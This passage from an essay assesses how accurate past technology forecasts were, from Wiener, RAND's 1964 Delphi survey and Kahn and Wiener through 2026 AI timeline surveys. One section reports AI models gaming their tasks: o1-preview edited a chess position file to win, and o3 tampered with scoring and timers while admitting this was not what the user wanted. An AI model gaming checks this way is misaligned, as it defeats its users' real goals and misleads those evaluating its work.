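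These numbers don't show why there were so few private jobs. Machines may have made workers unnecessary, or customers may have been spending too little to keep them busy. In 1966 a national commission on automation, which Congress had created in 1964, attributed the unemployment mainly to slow growth in demand. Its members included Reuther, Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM and Philip Sporn, the utility executive who had criticized the rush to breeder reactors. They reported that technology "eliminates jobs, not work", and that output per worker had been growing faster than before the war, but not fast enough to account for the unemployment. They nevertheless favored a minimum income and public jobs for people who could not find work, so their proposals overlapped with those of the Triple Revolution group.

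The two explanations implied different results if demand rose. Congress cut taxes in 1964, spending on the Vietnam War increased soon after, and unemployment fell from 5.7 percent in 1963 to 3.8 percent in 1966. The armed forces grew by about 400,000 between 1964 and 1966, roughly half a percent of the labor force, so the draft explains only a small part of the drop. Factories kept automating during those years. The commission's explanation was therefore the better one, and the pessimists had mistaken several years of weak demand for a permanent change.

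Simon (1966) made the same point in a letter to The New York Review of Books, writing that "economic institutions, not technology" determine the level of employment. He was replying to a review by the economist Robert Heilbroner, who feared that people would run out of things to buy. Technology Job Is No Excuse's *Automation Anxiety* (2013) quotes Heilbroner's calculation that if family incomes grew as Simon expected, they would reach $112,000 by 2045 and double again within a few decades. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* (2013), people at the time tended to see automation as a problem of abundance.

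Simon expected average family income, in 1966 dollars, to reach $14,000 in 1986 and $28,000 in 2006. The actual average in 2006 was about $77,000, or about $12,400 in 1966 dollars, less than half his forecast. He had assumed that the fast growth of the postwar years would continue. Heilbroner accepted the same growth rate for the sake of argument, so he was worrying about a level of wealth that most families never reached.

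### Sinick's verdict on Wiener

In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, asked Jonah Sinick how well people had planned for events decades away. In one of his case studies, *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* (Sinick, 2013), he concluded that Wiener had ignored how markets adjust and relied on a single argument that seemed strong: if a machine can do a worker's job, the employer will fire the worker, who will then be unemployed.

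Sinick borrowed an example of this adjustment from Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose a hot dog takes two units of labor and a bun takes one, so 30 units of labor produce ten of each. If a machine halves the labor for a hot dog, ten hot dogs and ten buns take only 20 units, and a third of the workers seem unnecessary. But if some of them move to making buns, everyone stays employed and the same 30 units produce fifteen of each. The example assumes that customers want the extra food and that workers can change jobs easily. One commenter objected that hiring has real costs, and the unemployment of the early 1960s shows that demand can also fall short for years.

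In emails with Muehlhauser published in *Can we know what to do about AI?* (2013), Sinick described Wiener as a hedgehog, a forecaster who relies on one big idea, and doubted that Wiener had made any falsifiable predictions. MIRI's *How effectively can we plan for future decades?* repeated Sinick's judgment that Wiener's concerns now look naive, but drew no confident conclusions about planning in general.

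Several readers objected. Sinick had worked mainly from a secondary paper that summarized Wiener's views, while one of his critics had read some of Wiener's own writing. This difference in sources matters most for Sinick's claim that Wiener failed to change his mind as evidence came in. When challenged, Sinick said he no longer necessarily stood by the claim and could not remember his reasons for it. The 1954 edition shows that Wiener revised his view at least once, although by 1964 he was again treating the danger as real.

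Wiener gave the same time scale, ten to twenty years, in both his letter to Reuther and his book. It was a rough guess, but it is precise enough to test, which answers another objection, that he gave no specific time scale and so cannot be shown to be wrong. The conditional form of the forecast is a better defense. Wiener said disaster would follow if industry pursued quick profits without restraint, and American workers had unions, unemployment insurance and a government that tried to support demand. But these existed in 1949, when he made the forecast, and he thought they would not be enough.

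A commenter also argued that Wiener's mistake was about technology, not economics. If machines could do everything a person of average intelligence can do for less than that person needs to live on, market adjustment would not save the person's job. The wage limit in the typing example supports this. Sinick is right about Wiener's forecast for the 1950s and 1960s, when most work still required people, but as the commenter says, those decades did not test what would happen if people were no longer needed for that work.

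### Employment research in 2025

Economists have started to look for such effects from AI programs that write and converse. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, 2025) studied payroll records covering millions of American workers. They found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen 13 percent since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. The comparison allowed for shocks that hit a whole company, but some of the decline could still come from the end of a hiring boom in technology.

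In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. They found almost no change in earnings or hours from chatbot use and could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. Both results can be true, since a company can stop hiring beginners without changing the pay or hours of its existing staff.

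Whether automation will cause lasting mass unemployment is still an open question. The record since 1949 is strong evidence that automating some tasks does not. But machines could not do nearly all tasks cheaply at any point in that period, and the evidence from the first few years of chatbots is too brief and too mixed to show what would happen if they could.

### Wiener on what machines are told to do

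Wiener's other forecast was about machines with the wrong purpose. In *The Monkey's Paw*, a horror story he liked to cite, a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener warned that a decision-making machine that cannot learn will carry out its instructions just as literally. He compared a machine that can learn to a genie let out of a bottle, because it need not make the decisions its owners would have made.

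He developed the warning in a 1960 article in *Science*. He argued that people who use a machine that works too fast for them to interfere should make sure the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Sinick thought the article too unspecific to assess. It gives no date or probability, so it cannot have a timing ratio or a Brier score. Its direction can still be judged, because the warning would have been wrong if engineers had found it easy to state a purpose correctly.

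In early 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior, told several models to win at chess against a much stronger program. OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes gave itself a winning position by editing the file that recorded where the pieces were. That June METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 had exploited flaws in the scoring in about 30 percent of its attempts at one set of research tasks. For example, when asked to make a program run faster, it might tamper with the timer. METR asked the model ten times whether the user had intended this, and it answered no each time. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report, a review by experts from many countries, noted that models had become more likely to exploit loopholes in their tests.

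The chess case resembles the monkey's paw, because the model satisfied the wording of the request and defeated its purpose. The o3 result is closer to the genie, because the model could state what the user wanted but did something else. Wiener described both problems decades before anyone could observe them in a general-purpose machine. But these failures happened in tests, where people could inspect and discard the results. They support his account of the mechanism, but they don't show how much damage it would do in a machine that nobody could stop in time.

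## What large sets of forecasts show about accuracy and reasoning

Several researchers have scored long lists of forecasts, because famous cases like those of Groves, Simon and Norbert Wiener cannot show how accurate forecasters usually were. On most of the lists from the 1960s, about half or fewer of the forecasts came true. But the results depend heavily on who grades the forecasts, and few of the studies can show why some forecasts were more accurate than others.

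### RAND's 1964 survey of experts

In a *Delphi study*, anonymous experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. Researchers at RAND invented the method because the loudest person in a meeting can win the argument and people dislike abandoning an opinion in front of colleagues. Gordon and Helmer published the first one in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. About half of the 82 worked for RAND or advised it. *The Delphi Method* (Gordon, 2016) lists the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke among the participants.

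Gordon and Helmer's six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and on average only 14 or 15 people per panel answered. The science panel began by listing inventions that the world needed and could have within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer sorted the suggestions into 49 items and asked the panelists how likely each item was to arrive in each of several periods. From the answers they worked out the year by which each panelist thought an item had a 50 percent chance of arriving. In later rounds they showed the panel where most answers lay, asked dissenters for their reasons, and passed those reasons on to everyone.

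The timing ratios in the table count from 1964.

| Forecast | Median date | Middle half of answers | What happened | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, cheap birth control, such as a pill | 1970 | 1970 to 1983 | Pill on sale in the United States since 1960 | None |
| Reliable weather forecasts | 1975 | 1972 to 1988 | Depends on what "reliable" means | None |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | 1980 to 2000 | Not by 2026 | At least 2.8 |
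| A machine that understands printed IQ tests and scores above 150 | 1990 | 1984 to 2000 | 2020s | A little over 2 |
| A direct link between brain and computer that extends intelligence | 2020 (science panel) | 1990 to never | Not by 2026 | At least 1.1 |

The experts disagreed more about distant events, and in a regular way. If the median date for an event was $x$ years ahead, the middle half of the answers ran on average from about

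$$\tfrac{2}{3}x \quad\text{to}\quad \tfrac{5}{3}x$$

years ahead. For an event expected in 2000, that means 1988 to 2024. A planner who looked only at the median would have missed most of what the survey had to offer.

Unusually for the time, Gordon and Helmer also asked members of three panels for the years by which they were 50 percent and 90 percent confident that an event would happen. The 90 percent year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50 percent year. If that ratio held for fusion power and the IQ machine, the typical respondent was 90 percent sure of fusion power by about 2004 and of the IQ machine by about 2011. Neither happened by then, so each forecast has a Brier score of 0.81, the same as Cockcroft's statement about ZETA. Two items are too few to judge the calibration of the whole survey, but they suggest that experts who allowed for long delays still allowed too little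 time.

Answers drew closer together over the rounds. For the median item, the range covered by the middle half of answers shrank to about five-eighths of its original width. Some of this agreement came from changing the questions. The automation panel first considered whether computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of its members said never. Gordon and Helmer then replaced this with the IQ test, a much easier goal, and added in the last round that "comprehend" meant only being able to answer the questions. The median moved to 1995 and then to 1990.

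The war panel forecast well. In January 1964 its median estimate of the chance of another major war within ten years was 10 percent, which has a Brier score of 0.01, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. C. P. Snow's certainty that some bombs would go off by 1970 scores 1. The panel's estimates had fallen since the first questionnaire in June 1963, and nobody who answered both times had raised the ten-year figure. Governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty between the two questionnaires, which may explain the drop.

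The automation panel shared the common fears of its time about automation. Its median date for automation displacing a quarter of the work force from offices and services was between 1974 and 1979, and a third of its members expected social upheaval. American unemployment was 5.8 percent in 1979. That does not strictly refute the forecast, because displaced workers could have found other jobs, but employment in offices and services had grown.

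### How the 1964 forecasts turned out

Nobody has produced an agreed score for the whole survey. Gordon later listed 13 forecasts that were "on target" and 5 big misses, which would be a hit rate of 72 percent. He called his review cursory, and the forecasts he listed were not a fair sample. All 13 hits came from the science panel, which dated 31 items, while four panels together dated 136. His list of misses includes fusion power and men on Mars but omits the permanent Moon base that the space panel expected by 1984.

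Several hits were easy. American women could already buy the contraceptive pill, and surgeons had successfully transplanted a kidney in 1954. Gordon also counts automated translation as a hit, which is right about the direction of progress but ignores the date. The science panel expected it between 1971 and 1975, but two years after the survey, the Pierce committee found that useful machine translation was not close. If people could first rely on it for ordinary text around 2016, the timing ratio is at least 4.7.

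Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short article for RAND, also counts translation as a success. She picks out population as a clear miss, because the experts thought there might be 8 billion people by 2100 and there were already 7.8 billion in 2020. This miss is more informative than it looks, because we can compare it with a baseline. The panel's median for 2000 was 5.1 billion. World population was about 3.1 billion at the time and growing by about 2 percent a year. Continuing that rate gives

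$$3.1 \times 1.02^{37} \approx 6.4 \text{ billion}.$$

The actual figure was 6.1 billion, so the trend line was 5 percent too high and the experts' forecast was 16 percent too low. Gordon and Helmer noticed at the time that their panel's forecast was well below the trend. The experts were right that growth would slow, but expected it too soon.

Graders can also reach different verdicts by reading the same forecast differently. The panel predicted "reliable weather forecasts". Gordon scores this as a hit, but he lists it as "more reliable weather forecasts", which was almost bound to come true. Muehlhauser uses the original wording as an example of a forecast that nobody can score, because it doesn't specify how accurate the weather forecasts would be. Gordon calls the prediction of "general immunization" against bacteria and viruses a big miss, but Muehlhauser points out that it could mean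 either one universal vaccine, which does not exist, or wide use of vaccines against several common diseases, which does.

Gordon and Helmer admitted that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, that people kept joining and leaving the panels, and that experts had answered questions outside their fields. They claimed only that careful guesses were better than careless ones, not that the forecasts were reliable.

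### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred technical innovations that they considered "very likely" in the last third of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright asked eight people with experience in science and industry to grade every item from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good one that had come true, a 3 meant something that had not happened yet, and a 5 meant a forecast that made the judge wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower.

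Muehlhauser reports that about 45 percent of the forecasts were accurate by this standard. The best included the pervasive use of computers in business and satellites that broadcast directly to homes. The worst included human hibernation, cheap missile defense and digging with nuclear explosives.

Averaging made the standard stricter than it sounds. If seven judges gave a forecast a 2 and one gave it a 3, the average was 2.125 and the forecast failed. The futurist Andy Hines later graded the same hundred items himself, trying to be tough, and found that 49 percent had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25 percent had come close. Counting the near misses as successes raises the hit rate to about three-quarters.

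Both figures are lower than the confidence Kahn and Wiener seem to have had. They wrote that a responsible person could argue that each innovation was very likely by 2000, and that they would probably agree in "about 90-95 per cent" of cases. Muehlhauser first considered a generous reading, in which they gave most items a good chance, perhaps 65 to 90 percent each. He rejected it because Kahn and Wiener went on to list 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17 and 83 percent. If the hundred main items were more likely than these, each had to be above 83 percent.

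With 45 percent of the forecasts true, giving each one 90 to 95 percent confidence produces a Brier score of 0.45 to 0.50, about twice as bad as the 0.25 from saying 50 percent every time. Even saying 65 percent every time would score 0.29. Muehlhauser compares this with experiments in which untrained people who were 90 percent sure of their answers to general-knowledge questions were right 70 to 80 percent of the time. Kahn and Wiener did much worse than that on Albright's count, and about the same if we accept Hines's near misses. They wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict the future, but it is hard to read a list of "very likely" innovations any other way.

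### Why the computing forecasts did better

Albright sorted the hundred innovations into nine fields, including transport, health, materials, defense and aerospace. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct. No other field did better than 50 percent. If computing and communication made up between a tenth and a fifth of the list, 36 to 41 percent of the remaining forecasts were correct.

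Albright attributes this to long-running trends in computing that were already under way in 1967. Components were getting better and cheaper every year, which made new uses affordable, brought in more people and paid for further improvement. A forecaster could extend those trends and ask what people would do with the results, but hibernation research had no similar trends to extend.

The economist John Kay also looked at Kahn and Wiener's forecasts. According to Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, anyone who projected past progress in materials, transport, medicines and ways of living from 1966 would have expected far more than happened, and electronics was the only area where they would have expected too little. Kahn and Wiener's computing forecasts could be both correct and too cautious, because most of them only said that something would exist or become common. They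 were therefore judged on direction and not on scale. For example, "pervasive business use of computers" is correct whether a firm has one computer or ten thousand.

It was also an easy forecast, since businesses were already using thousands of computers. Without a poll from 1967 as a baseline, we cannot tell whether Kahn and Wiener understood computing better than other fields or just made safer statements about it.

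Another weakness of Albright's advice to look for sustained trends is that rapid growth may not last. Orders for nuclear power stations were also rising quickly in 1967, and the planners who extended that trend to 2000 were wrong by a factor of four or more. A falling cost per component is a better reason to expect growth than a rising number of orders, but Albright's grades can't confirm this, because he chose the explanation after seeing which field's forecasts were most accurate.

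Kay adds that some of the innovations failed because nobody wanted them, such as automated grocery and department stores, which he says were technically feasible when he wrote. Forecasters of nuclear proliferation had also mistakenly assumed that what was feasible would be wanted.

### Science-fiction writers and professional futurists

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky paid Arb Research, a small consultancy, to score the nonfiction predictions of Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He wanted people who had thought about technology but were not famous for being right, and he picked these three because readers call them the "Big Three" of science fiction. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb collected 475 documents, about a third of the three writers' published nonfiction. They and hired helpers graded hundreds of predictions for accuracy and rated their difficulty from 1, for something people already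 knew, to 5, for a prediction with no trend behind it.

On Cold Takes, Karnofsky reports that Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time and Heinlein about 35 percent of the time. Asimov impressed Karnofsky most because his correct predictions were often detailed and not obvious. Heinlein's were mostly obvious or hard to interpret, such as his prediction that there would be no time travel. Heinlein also wrote in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and in another that medicine would conquer it, so one of the two predictions was bound to be right.

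Karnofsky called the record "fine," meaning roughly that the three writers did as well as a thoughtful person does at most things attempted without much preparation. He had a stake in the answer because he was defending his own long-range forecasts against the objection that nobody can make such forecasts. But he chose the writers before he knew their scores, which most people who cite old predictions don't do. Arb also offered to pay readers for each error they found.

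Dan Luu reached a much harsher conclusion after looking at a different group of forecasters. From Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, he graded those whose predictions were old and clear enough to assess.

| Forecaster | Luu's hit rate | What the forecaster relied on, according to Luu |
|---|---|---|
| Michio Kaku | 3% | Exponential progress in quantum physics, computing and biotechnology |
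| Ray Kurzweil | 7% | Exponential progress in nearly everything |
| Patrick Dixon | 10% | Existing trends, with less exaggeration |
| Steve Yegge | 50% | Detailed knowledge of the software industry |
| Bryan Caplan | 100% | Betting against other people's extreme claims |

Others on the list made too few clear predictions for Luu to calculate a percentage, including two from the 1960s, Buckminster Fuller and Jacque Fresco. Luu found no accurate predictions by either. Yegge and Caplan were not on the list. Luu added them from memory because he needed successful forecasters for comparison, and he admits that this could bias the result. Caplan's perfect score is also hard to compare with other hit rates because he mostly bet that nothing dramatic would happen.

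Luu's analysis of individual arguments is more useful than his percentages. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil claimed that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and predicted that within ten years it would be adding more than a year. The real figure was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. Kurzweil also assumed that the gains were accelerating, but they were not.

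### How much depends on the grader

Kurzweil's predictions are the best case for comparing graders, because several people have judged them. He gave himself 86 percent. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers assess the predictions in one of his books, called the results surprisingly good, and found Kurzweil's self-assessment very inaccurate. Luu gave him 7 percent, using a list on Wikipedia that an admirer had cited as proof of Kurzweil's accuracy. The lists were not identical, which explains part of the gap between the scores, but probably not all of it.

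Much of the difference between reported hit rates probably comes from how graders treat unclear cases. Suppose three graders agree that out of 100 predictions, 30 are plainly right, 30 are plainly wrong and 40 could go either way. A strict grader who counts the unclear cases as wrong reports a hit rate of 30 percent. A generous one who counts them as right reports 70 percent, and one who leaves them out reports 50 percent.

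In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though a manned expedition would be "in the works". Karnofsky counts this forecast as correct and impressive, and it looks good next to the RAND survey of the same year, which predicted men on Mars by 2000. But in 2014 NASA had only a general aim of sending people in the 2030s, with no approved mission and no lander, so a strict grader could count only the first half of the forecast as correct.

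In 2025 Jonny Spicer of the organization Sage tried to make grading cheaper by using language models. *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* describes a test on a newspaper article by Asimov from which Arb had taken 14 predictions. OpenAI's GPT-4o was too erratic, finding between 6 and 17 predictions in the same text. OpenAI's o1 found 12 to 17. In a typical run, o1 found 10 of Arb's 14 predictions and gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb had.

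Agreement in seven out of ten cases is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent, because the sample is so small. Spicer had also adjusted his instructions to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's, which were more lenient, so the agreement doesn't independently confirm either set of scores. A model could still help by applying one standard to thousands of old predictions, which no team of volunteers has managed, but someone would have to choose that standard first.

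### What experiments have shown

The forecasters in the graded lists differed in many ways at once, so to learn whether a method makes people more accurate, researchers have to assign people to different methods and compare the results. They have rarely done this, and never for forecasts decades ahead.

In 1968, RAND ran experiments on the Delphi method. Groups of students estimated answers to almanac-style factual questions, then either discussed them face to face or received anonymous feedback. Discussion more often made the group's estimates worse, while anonymous feedback more often improved them. This is good evidence that the method can improve guesses about existing facts, but little evidence about whether it can improve forecasts such as fusion power in 1986, because the answers to the students' questions were already known.

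Critics soon doubted that the benefit extended to forecasting. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which RAND itself published, Sackman concluded that the conventional Delphi method was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. For *Should we trust the oracle?*, Kreling asked the contributors to a 1969 Delphi study to review their own predictions. They judged the forecasts over-optimistic, and many had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project. Neither work compared Delphi forecasts with those that similar experts made by another method, so they show that Delphi did not guarantee accuracy, but not that it made forecasts less accurate.

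The strongest experiments come from the Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock helped to lead from 2011 to 2015 in a tournament funded by American intelligence. The researchers gave some volunteers, chosen at random, a short training in probability that taught them, among other things, to start with how often similar events had happened. The trained group's Brier scores were roughly 10 percent better. Because the training was assigned at random, it must have caused the improvement. But as Muehlhauser notes, most of these forecasts were about events only one to six months away.

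### Foxes, specialists and trend lines

The other findings about accuracy are all correlations. The best known comes from Tetlock's earlier project, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), in which 284 experts made about 28,000 forecasts of politics and economics. He divided them into hedgehogs, who rely on a single big idea, and foxes, who combine many. The hedgehogs were more likely to call something certain or impossible. The foxes did better than random guessing and sometimes better than a simple extrapolation, but not by much. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the groups differed in their style of thinking, not in their politics, qualifications or access to secrets.

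Luu found the same pattern among his futurists, and he says he avoided other people's studies of forecasting until he had nearly finished his own. Considering several explanations may itself improve accuracy, because it gives a forecaster more chances to notice that one of them is wrong. But Tetlock could not turn hedgehogs into foxes and see whether they improved, and cautious people may be drawn to both many ideas and moderate probabilities. The labels are also easy to apply in hindsight. Gordon Moore could be called a hedgehog for relying on one curve in 1965, or a fox for also checking heat, size and manufacturing faults.

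Expert knowledge has a less consistent record. *Expert Political Judgment* found that specialists had trouble predicting better than people from other fields. But when Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts from the same project after 25 years, specialists had done better on nuclear weapons. By 1988, unlike in 1963, a specialist could know which governments had been working on a bomb and which had given up. Very few states acquired one after that, so the result depends on a handful of cases. The specialists may also have differed from the generalists in more than knowledge.

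Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked predictions by Americans in the half century before the atomic bomb. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise was only weakly associated with accuracy, and expertise in the subject of the forecast was not associated with it at all. Wise also found that people predicted the effects of technology significantly less well than the technology itself. The automation debate followed this pattern. Norbert Wiener described the factory controller quite accurately but was wrong about unemployment.

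Armstrong and colleagues found no visible difference between experts' and non-experts' predictions of when machines will match human intelligence. The predicted dates varied widely and did not converge over time, so expertise had not produced agreement. Whether the experts were more accurate was still unknown in 2014, because the event had not happened and nobody could score the dates. They also cite research showing that people tend to develop expert judgment when they get quick, clear feedback on many similar cases, as weather forecasters do, but people who predict the arrival of thinking machines get no such feedback.

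Armstrong and colleagues conclude that explicit models do better than judgment. Their main evidence is only five case studies, but a larger collection of forecasts supports the same conclusion. Fye and colleagues (2013) graded several hundred technology forecasts and tested whether nine features were related to accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Forecasts from quantitative methods, such as trend extrapolation, were more accurate than those from expert opinion, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Expert opinion was better for predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were better for predicting when. Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than those about other technologies.

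The researchers could not explain why forecasts about computers were more accurate. Forecasts made with quantitative methods may have done better because they addressed easier questions, since people extrapolate when they have a long series of measurements and ask experts when they don't. Muehlhauser, who commissioned his own study from the same researchers, did not find their comparison with random guessing convincing.

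Even if models are better on average, a forecaster still needs to know which trend to trust. Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the model would still have held. They apply this test to the economist Robin Hanson's model, which predicts the next great change in human history from the dates of earlier ones, such as the start of farming and industry. A different climate or less coal in Europe could easily have moved those dates by centuries, so the pattern looks accidental. Moore's law does better on this test, because they could think of few events that would have stopped it other than the collapse of industrial civilization and perhaps the absence of a free market.

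The nuclear projections of the late 1960s would have failed this test, because higher oil prices or a few bad construction projects were enough to make them wrong, and a planner in 1967 could have thought of both.

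## What the record means for forecasts of advanced AI

In 2026, forecasts of advanced AI ranged from 2028 to after 2100. Forecasters disagreed about the pace of progress, but they were also predicting different things. Similarly, people who said the Soviet bomb was "five years" away variously meant a reactor, a test or a stockpile.

### What forecasters expected in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. Its participants are AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a round from April and May 2026 in which participants were asked about artificial general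 intelligence, or AGI. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system is compared with how well people performed in 2025, and running it may cost no more than five times as much as human labor.

Panelists estimated the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this would happen, they also estimated the year. The median expert put the probability at 80 percent and the year at 2050, with a 25 percent chance that it would happen in 2039 or earlier and a 75 percent chance that it would happen in 2065 or earlier. The median superforecaster also gave 80 percent, but put the year at 2047.

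The year 2050 therefore doesn't mean that experts gave AGI an even chance of arriving by then. Including the 20 percent chance that it does not come this century, the probability is

$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$$

by 2050, 20 percent by 2039 and 60 percent by 2065. It reaches 50 percent in about 2057. These figures are approximate, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

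The experts also disagreed widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the forecasts were far less dramatic than the warnings from leaders of AI companies.

People inside one of those companies expected faster progress. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey by Anthropic in which 91 percent of its own staff and 39 percent of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the survey, the question was whether this would be technically possible, regardless of whether anyone used AI that way. The survey covered 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults from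 an online panel. When the pollster repeated the public survey in September, the share of adults who expected this had risen to 44 percent.

These percentages are shares of people, not probabilities. If every employee had thought the chance was 60 percent, all of them could have answered yes. The public could also answer "don't know". Between 12 and 21 percent did, depending on the question, and the researchers left those answers out. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. These differences are too small to explain the gap between 39 and 91 percent.

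The AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, makes forecasts by extending measured trends. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) concerns an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the group's first update of 2026, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The Q2.5 update made the group's forecasts slightly earlier still.

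| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | AGI, as the panel defines it | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Anthropic staff | AI able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 91% say by 2030 |
| US adults | The same | 39% say by 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland | Automated Coder | Median mid-2030 |

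The AI Futures Project builds on measurements by METR, which times human experts on software tasks and then finds the longest tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. METR calls this length the model's time horizon. A much simplified version of the method shows what such a forecast depends on. If the horizon is now $H_0$ and doubles every $D$ months, it reaches a required length $H^*$ after

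$$T = D \log_2\frac{H^*}{H_0}$$

months. In May 2026 METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes at 80 percent success. Suppose that $D$ is seven months, roughly METR's estimate of the long-run pace, and that an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. The answer is 40 months, which means September 2029. If it needs a working year of 2,000 hours, the date moves only to October 2031. But if the doubling time is 14 months, the two dates become 2033 and 2037.

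If the trend continues, a forecaster can be wrong about the required horizon by a factor of twelve and still miss the date by only about two years. Forecasters still have to judge whether a model that does well on METR's tasks could replace a company's engineers, because the trend doesn't measure that.

### How recent forecasts of AI have scored

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of the 172 questions that had known answers. The table shows the probabilities that participants had given to what AI later achieved.

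| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Actual score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Actual score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached gold-medal level at the olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters' estimate of 2.3 percent therefore has a Brier score of 0.95, and the specialists' estimate of 8.6 percent has a score of 0.84.

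The benchmark questions asked for a number, so a Brier score suits them less well. If the percentages are the chances of a score at least as high as the actual one, a well-calibrated forecaster's percentages should average about 50 over many questions. All eight percentages in the table are below 50. But the four results are not independent, because the same advances in language models contributed to all of them.

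The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would be capturing 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the specialists' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the specialists $3.50. Both groups expected too little from software and too much from industrial plants, much as forecasters in the 1960s underestimated computer chips and overestimated nuclear power stations.

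Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple baselines, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend baseline.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, found errors in the same direction in forecasting contests he began running in 2021. In the first, forecasters expected the best model to score about 13 percent on the MATH benchmark by June 2022, and it scored 50 percent. Reviewers disagree about who did worst. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), professional superforecasters underestimated progress most, and machine-learning researchers improved by the second year. *The AI Risk Spectrum*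 (2025) reports that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. It adds that in mid-2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, researchers surveyed by the group AI Impacts thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay.

The LEAP panel, which began in 2025, has also been too cautious so far. Murphy and colleagues report that its median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026. The forecast's Brier score is a respectable 0.16, but the proof came surprisingly early, about a year after the panel's report. If the chance is the same every year, 60 percent over fifteen years works out to about 6 percent a year.

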